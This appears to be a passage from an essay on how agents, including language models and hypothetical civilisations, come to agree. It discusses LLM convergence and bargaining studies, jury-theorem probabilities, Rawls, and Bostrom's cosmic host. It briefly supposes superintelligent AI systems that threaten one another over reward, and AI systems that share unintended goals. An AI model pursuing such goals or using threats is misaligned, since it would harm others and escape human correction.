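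Some models moved further toward their partners than others. On a scale where 0 means that a model ends where it would have ended with a copy of itself, and 1 means that it moves all the way to its partner's usual position, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. The models had nothing to exchange, so this difference doesn't show that Claude Haiku had more bargaining power. Much of what they picked up from each other was style. For example, Claude Haiku's partners began commenting on the conversation itself, as it does. The models' positions on the topic didn't reliably converge. The Grok model still strongly supported the proposal even when its responses had become more like its partner's. Two agents can therefore become more alike, and one can move more than the other, without a bargain or a shared value.

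### Similar totals from different strategies

Researchers can also give models different values and watch them bargain. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, where groups of three players traded coloured chips. Each player started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value between 10 cents and a dollar for every other colour. The players took turns proposing trades, with three proposals each.

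The study involved 216 people, and AI agents that played from the same starting positions. Every group contained only one kind of player. The researchers compared each group's gains with the most it could have gained without leaving any player worse off. In games with three colours, groups of people achieved 59% of this maximum and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62%. From these totals alone, one might conclude that GPT-4o bargains much as people do.

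The proposals were quite different. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, and many later said they had tried to be fair. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it requested, sometimes five for one, and other GPT-4o agents readily accepted. This led to quick deals but often left an agent without the chips it needed for a better trade later. A third kind of player, a program the researchers wrote for this game, estimated what the others valued and proposed trades that favoured itself. The others rejected many of its proposals, yet groups of these programs made the largest gains, 74% to 80% of the maximum across the three versions of the game.

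All the players were bargaining, so the study doesn't compare bargaining with convergence. It does show that even when an agreement is known to be a bargain, the total can reveal little about how it was reached. The language models date from May 2024, and newer ones may bargain differently. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's generosity may come from training on cooperative conversations, but they couldn't test this.

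GPT-4o's habit of conceding did its groups little harm because every partner conceded too. If one player had been greedier, the total might have been similar, but it would probably have been divided much less equally. Mixed groups would therefore reveal more than the study's uniform ones. An experimenter could replace one GPT-4o agent with the self-interested program, keep the chips and their values the same, and see whether the remaining agents became less generous. If they kept offering five chips for one, their generosity would not depend on getting similar treatment in return.

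## What depends on the route

People who can't find out how an agreement arose may still have to decide how far to trust it. Someone who learns that many civilisations follow the same norm might ask whether it is right, whether it will last, whether the civilisations could turn on one another, and whether newcomers should follow it too. The route to agreement matters to all four questions, though sometimes in unexpected ways.

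### Agreement as evidence of truth

Suppose five judges each have to decide whether a defendant is guilty. Each is right with probability 0.6, and an observer starts out thinking guilt and innocence equally likely. If the judges decide independently, the probability that all five say "guilty" is 0.6⁵, or 0.0778, if the defendant is guilty and 0.4⁵, or 0.0102, if the defendant is innocent. When all five do say "guilty", the observer's probability of guilt should rise from 0.5 to

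0.0778 / (0.0778 + 0.0102) = 0.88.

Now suppose all five judges took their verdict from one newspaper column, which is right with probability 0.6. The observer learns only the column's verdict from their agreement, so the probability of guilt is 0.6. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) argue similarly in *Independent Opinions?* that if most people blindly follow one opinion leader, the majority is no more likely to be right than the leader.

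Judges who never influence one another may still reach verdicts that share a common cause, as Reichenbach's principle allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives examples such as the same witness, the same concepts or the same hot courtroom. A secret ballot removes none of these. Suppose the evidence is sound in 80% of cases, where each judge is right 70% of the time, and misleading in the rest, where each judge is right only 20% of the time. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, but a unanimous verdict from five judges is right with probability 0.67, instead of the 0.88 it would be if their verdicts were independent. Adding judges makes a majority more accurate, but even a majority of a thousand would be right only about 80% of the time, because it would nearly always be wrong when the evidence was misleading.

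Unanimity can be a sign of a common cause. Five independent judges of this quality all agree less than 9% of the time, while five readers of the same column always agree. An observer who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the column had determined all the verdicts should raise this to 56% on learning that the judges were unanimous. The verdict is then right with probability 0.73. A four-to-one verdict would be better evidence, at 0.77, because the dissenter shows that the judges didn't all copy the column.

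A bargained verdict may have no connection with the facts. One judge might support a conviction today in return for another's support for an acquittal tomorrow. If they would have made the same deal whether or not the defendant was guilty, the observer's probability should stay at 0.5. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller calls this a "non-cognitive consensus", which people are likely to form whether or not the view they agree on is true. His example is the US National Academy of Sciences' 1956 report on the effects of atomic radiation. The leading geneticists who drafted it disagreed about how much radiation was safe but hid this because they feared that physicists would claim authority over the subject and that the public would cope badly with uncertainty.

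Other bargains preserve some information. Suppose the five judges first vote independently and in secret, and the losing side then agrees to support the verdict in public in return for a lighter sentence. The public agreement shows which side had the majority, and a majority of five such judges is right with probability 0.68.

| How the five judges came to agree | Probability that the verdict is right |
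|---|---|
| Each decided independently | 0.88 |
| The minority agreed to support the majority | 0.68 |
| Each assessed the same evidence, which misleads in one case out of five | 0.67 |
| One common cause fixed every verdict | 0.60 |
| They made a deal that had nothing to do with the facts | 0.50 |

A compromise between people who judged separately can thus be better evidence than a sincere consensus that came from a single source. To know how strong an agreement is as evidence, an observer has to find out how many separate judgements went into it, and the fact that the parties converged isn't enough to show this.

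Miller suggests inferring knowledge from a consensus only when knowledge is the best explanation of it. He thinks it is when the parties share standards of evidence, several kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion, and the parties are socially diverse. Diversity helps because people with different backgrounds are less likely to share a bias. But parties to a bargain are often diverse too, since people with different interests have the most to trade. So a statement signed by rivals is good evidence of knowledge only if they didn't sign it in exchange for concessions from one another.

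All these calculations assume there is a correct answer for the judges to find. Dietrich and Spiekermann explicitly set aside views on which people's opinions make an answer correct. If forests and libraries are valuable only because of what agents want, A and B's agreement that both are valuable is evidence only about A and B.

### Whether the agreement lasts

Rawls's *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) argued that the stability of an agreement depends on people's reasons for supporting it, an argument he developed in *Political Liberalism* (1993). His example of a modus vivendi is a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Each keeps the treaty because breaking it would not be in its interest, but either would pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions changed. He thought toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century was also a modus vivendi.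 Both believed rulers had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so toleration would end once either side became dominant.

In an overlapping consensus, people with different doctrines support the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. Rawls imagines a society with three groups. One holds a religious doctrine that requires toleration, another accepts the liberal philosophy of Kant or Mill, and the last accepts the political principles without basing them on any wider doctrine. No group would abandon the principles if it became powerful enough to impose its own way of life. Rawls treats this as the test of whether people support the principles for their own sake. People who pass it have converged on those principles, though they still disagree about religion and much else.

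Some people could fail the test without having made a bargain. Rawls doubts that utilitarians can belong to a consensus of this kind, because restricting some people's basic liberties might sometimes maximise total welfare. A utilitarian who supports religious freedom may want nothing from other groups in return, but still supports it only as a means to greater welfare.

A and B's even trade shows how a change in power can upset a bargain. Suppose each has 10 units of land, and the winner of a war would take all 20. B gets 30 libraries from the trade and could build 40 if it won a war, so it would do better to attack if its chance of winning rose above 75%. With an 80% chance, B would expect 32 libraries from a war and A would expect 8 forests, but both would prefer a deal that produces 21 forests and 33 libraries. A shift in power may therefore lead to new terms instead of a war. Unless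 B were certain to win, some deal would be better for both than war. If A and B both valued forests and libraries equally, neither would have a reason to attack at any odds.

A bargain can also allow for changes in power. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that parties can have a self-interested reason to accept losing an election, since they may win a later one. Suppose a term in government is worth 10 to a party, a term in opposition is worth 4, and attempting a coup is worth 6 per term on average. A patient party that expects to win half of all elections averages 7 under democracy, so it should accept a defeat. It has reason to attempt a coup only if it expects to win fewer than a third of future elections. Rawls's treaty has no comparable way for the weaker state to regain power.

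Binding contracts could make bargains even more stable. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest in their Forethought essay that superintelligent AI could make "iron-clad contracts" possible. If A and B had such a contract, B could not use its new army to demand better terms, and it would have to keep planting forests even if its values changed.

The contract would also preserve the balance of power at the time the agents signed it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the timing of a bargain can make a large difference. Some people might now be satisfied with a modest share of resources, because the first few things they buy matter most to them. Once they are rich, they may value each further galaxy as much as the last and be much harder to satisfy. Those who sign early could be bound to terms they would later reject.

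Shared values are not permanent either. Rawls says that support for the political principles will survive shifts in power as long as people's doctrines are "affirmed and not revised". The comparison is somewhat unfair to bargains, since he lets power vary while holding doctrines fixed. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect future people to be able to change themselves drastically, for example by enhancing their bodies or by running their minds on computers and modifying them. People who agree today might soon stop agreeing after such changes.

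When shared values diverge, there may be no deal to replace them. Suppose A and B start with shared values, and B then comes to value a library as much as four forests. As in the earlier case with these values, B builds libraries instead of planting forests, which reduces A's utility by a third. A would like B to replant the trees but has nothing to offer in return, because A's land already holds 30 libraries, which is exactly what B wants there.

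Convergence is more stable than a bargain if power changes faster than values and contracts are hard to enforce, but less stable if values change quickly and contracts are reliable.

### Exposure to threats

Agents with different values can hurt each other as well as trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice could commit herself to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources to use for something he thinks worthless. Whether or not he agrees, Bob will probably think the world worse than if Alice had never existed.

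The same could happen to B. Suppose B cares about animals as well as libraries, and A could use one unit of its land for a cruel farm that B considers as bad as the loss of 20 libraries. A threatens to build the farm unless B plants forests on all its land, and offers nothing in return. If B gives in, A gets 40 forests and B gets nothing. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, B has 10 libraries and the farm, for a utility of −10, compared with 10 if A did not exist. A would lose only one forest by carrying out the threat, but even this gives it a reason to back down, so B will believe the threat only if A binds itself in advance.

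This kind of threat worsens the other side's disagreement point. A plans to build the farm only because B hates it. Gauthier's rule against gains made through threats would exclude the threat, but A has no reason to accept that rule if threats work.

Moorhouse and MacAskill worry most about threats that agents carry out. One cruel farm would cancel the 20 libraries that B gains from the even trade, though it uses only a tenth of A's land. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good things, and they may also take fewer resources to produce. Executed threats could then destroy most of the future's value while using only a small share of resources.

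How much is lost also depends on how a view combines good and bad. Suppose a future contains 900 units of good and 100 units of bad, and no future can be worth more than 100. If a view subtracts the bad from the good before applying this limit, the future is worth 100. If it limits the good to 100 and then subtracts the bad, the future is worth nothing. So threats are a minor problem on some views and a disaster on others.

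Moorhouse and MacAskill don't estimate how often agents would carry out threats. An agent doesn't have to carry out a threat that succeeds, and would usually have no reason to make one if it could predict a refusal. Agents who predicted one another well might therefore seldom carry out threats, but they could still make mistakes, or punish a refusal to show others that their threats are serious. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede they have not studied the problem in depth. Little public research exists, partly because drawing attention to threats could make them more common.

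Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are willing. A legal system might prevent this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure that everyone would accept one or that it would last. Iron-clad contracts may not help, because the technology that lets a party bind itself to a trade might also let it bind itself to a threat.

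Agents with identical utility functions and beliefs have no reason to threaten each other. If A and B hated the cruel farm equally, building it would hurt A as much as B. A would also have nothing to demand, since B would already be using its land as A wanted.

This protection is weaker if the agents have different beliefs. Suppose both value forests and libraries equally, but B thinks a disease will kill any trees it plants, so it plans to build 10 libraries. A thinks there is no disease and that B could have 30 forests instead. A could threaten to burn down 15 of its own libraries unless B plants the trees. B would expect to lose 10 libraries by planting and 15 by refusing, so it should give in. If B refused anyway, and A had bound itself to carry out the threat, A would burn down 15 libraries that both of them value.

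Agents can also have values that are alike in form but not the same. Bostrom gives the example of superintelligent AI systems that each want high reward for themselves. An observer might describe their goals in the same words, but their values have not converged, and each system could threaten to reduce another's reward.

Shared values don't protect agents from outsiders. Suppose another agent, C, can destroy 20 libraries. If A wants only forests and B wants only libraries, C can use this threat to demand land from B but not from A. If both value libraries, C can demand land from either. The same is true of agents who merge their utility functions. They would have no reason to threaten each other after the merger, but if A used threats while they were negotiating the weights, the merged agent would keep favouring forests.

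### Authority over outsiders

Newcomers who had no part in making a norm may still have reason to follow it. Bostrom considers whether humans, and any superintelligence they build, have reason to follow the norms of the cosmic host. Some of the reasons are prudential, since the host may treat newcomers well or badly depending on how they behave. These reasons don't require the host's members to share any values, because a group of powerful civilisations can punish rule-breakers even if the rules are a compromise that none of them likes. But if that compromise collapses when the balance of power changes, the prudential reason to follow it may disappear too.

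Bostrom also gives three kinds of moral reason, which he calls constitutive, derivative and epistemic. The epistemic reason is that the host's members are probably better judges of morality than humans, as they are in almost every other field. It applies if moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone wants or agrees to.

If the members bargained over the norms, however, the norms may not express anybody's opinion. When B has 20 units of land, for example, A might believe that all the land should be forest and B that it should all be libraries, so neither thinks Nash's solution is the best way to use it. An outsider who wanted to know the best use would learn more by asking either of them for its honest view than from the bargain. If each member of the host were right 95% of the time, one member's honest view would be better evidence than the agreement of five independent judges who are each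 right 60% of the time.

Convergence doesn't guarantee that the epistemic reason applies. If most of the host were AI systems that had ended up with the same unintended goals, as Bostrom thinks possible, their agreement would be no more independent than that of judges who had all read the same column. Conversely, a bargain might contain some good evidence. If rivals who fought over every other clause had all proposed the same ban on torture before the talks began, and none had asked for anything in return, the ban would be better evidence than the rest of the treaty.

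The constitutive reason is that cosmic norms, or an idealised version of them, might be part of what makes things right or wrong. On the simplest version of this view, a bargained norm has as much authority as any other, because what matters is that the norm exists. This is uncomfortable, because the 20-unit deal treats a library as worth three forests. If its terms were part of morality, C would have to accept that a library really is worth three forests, and would have been worth something else if B had owned less.

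Bostrom suggests that the relevant norms might be moderately idealised. One could ask, for example, what the members would accept if they didn't know how powerful they were, much as Rawls does in his original position. This idealisation would make the constitutive reason more plausible but would also weaken the authority of norms that powerful members had bargained for. C would have reason to follow the existing terms only where they matched the idealised ones.

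The derivative reason comes from ordinary moral reasons to cooperate with others or respect their wishes. Bostrom's examples are a traveller whose companions in a sleeping compartment all want the window open, a guest whose host has odd house rules, and an immigrant who must obey laws made by others. The reason doesn't seem to depend on convergence in any of these cases. A couple might ban shoes indoors because one of them agreed to it in exchange for keeping a dog, but a guest should still take off their shoes. Most laws are compromises too, and immigrants still have reason to obey them.

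This reason is therefore the most likely of the three to hold if powerful members bargained over the norms, but it has limits. Guests choose to visit, and a couple's rules apply to their own house, whereas humans did not choose to enter the cosmos, and the host might make rules about places it has no right to control. The laws that Bostrom's immigrant has to put up with are also only mildly harmful. If A and B settle a dispute by agreeing to divide C's island, C may be too weak to resist, but their agreement gives C no moral reason to hand over the land.

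Bostrom might object that this judgement relies too much on C's own idea of fairness. He accepts that cosmic norms could give more weight to members with more power or resources, and he lists other ways to distribute influence, including one vote per person, per civilisation or per unit of energy. He thinks newcomers shouldn't insist on the scheme that seems fairest to them if the cosmic order uses another. This advice is reasonable if the members had good grounds for their scheme that a newcomer might not yet understand, but it is much less persuasive if the strongest members got the scheme they wanted because the others couldn't safely refuse.
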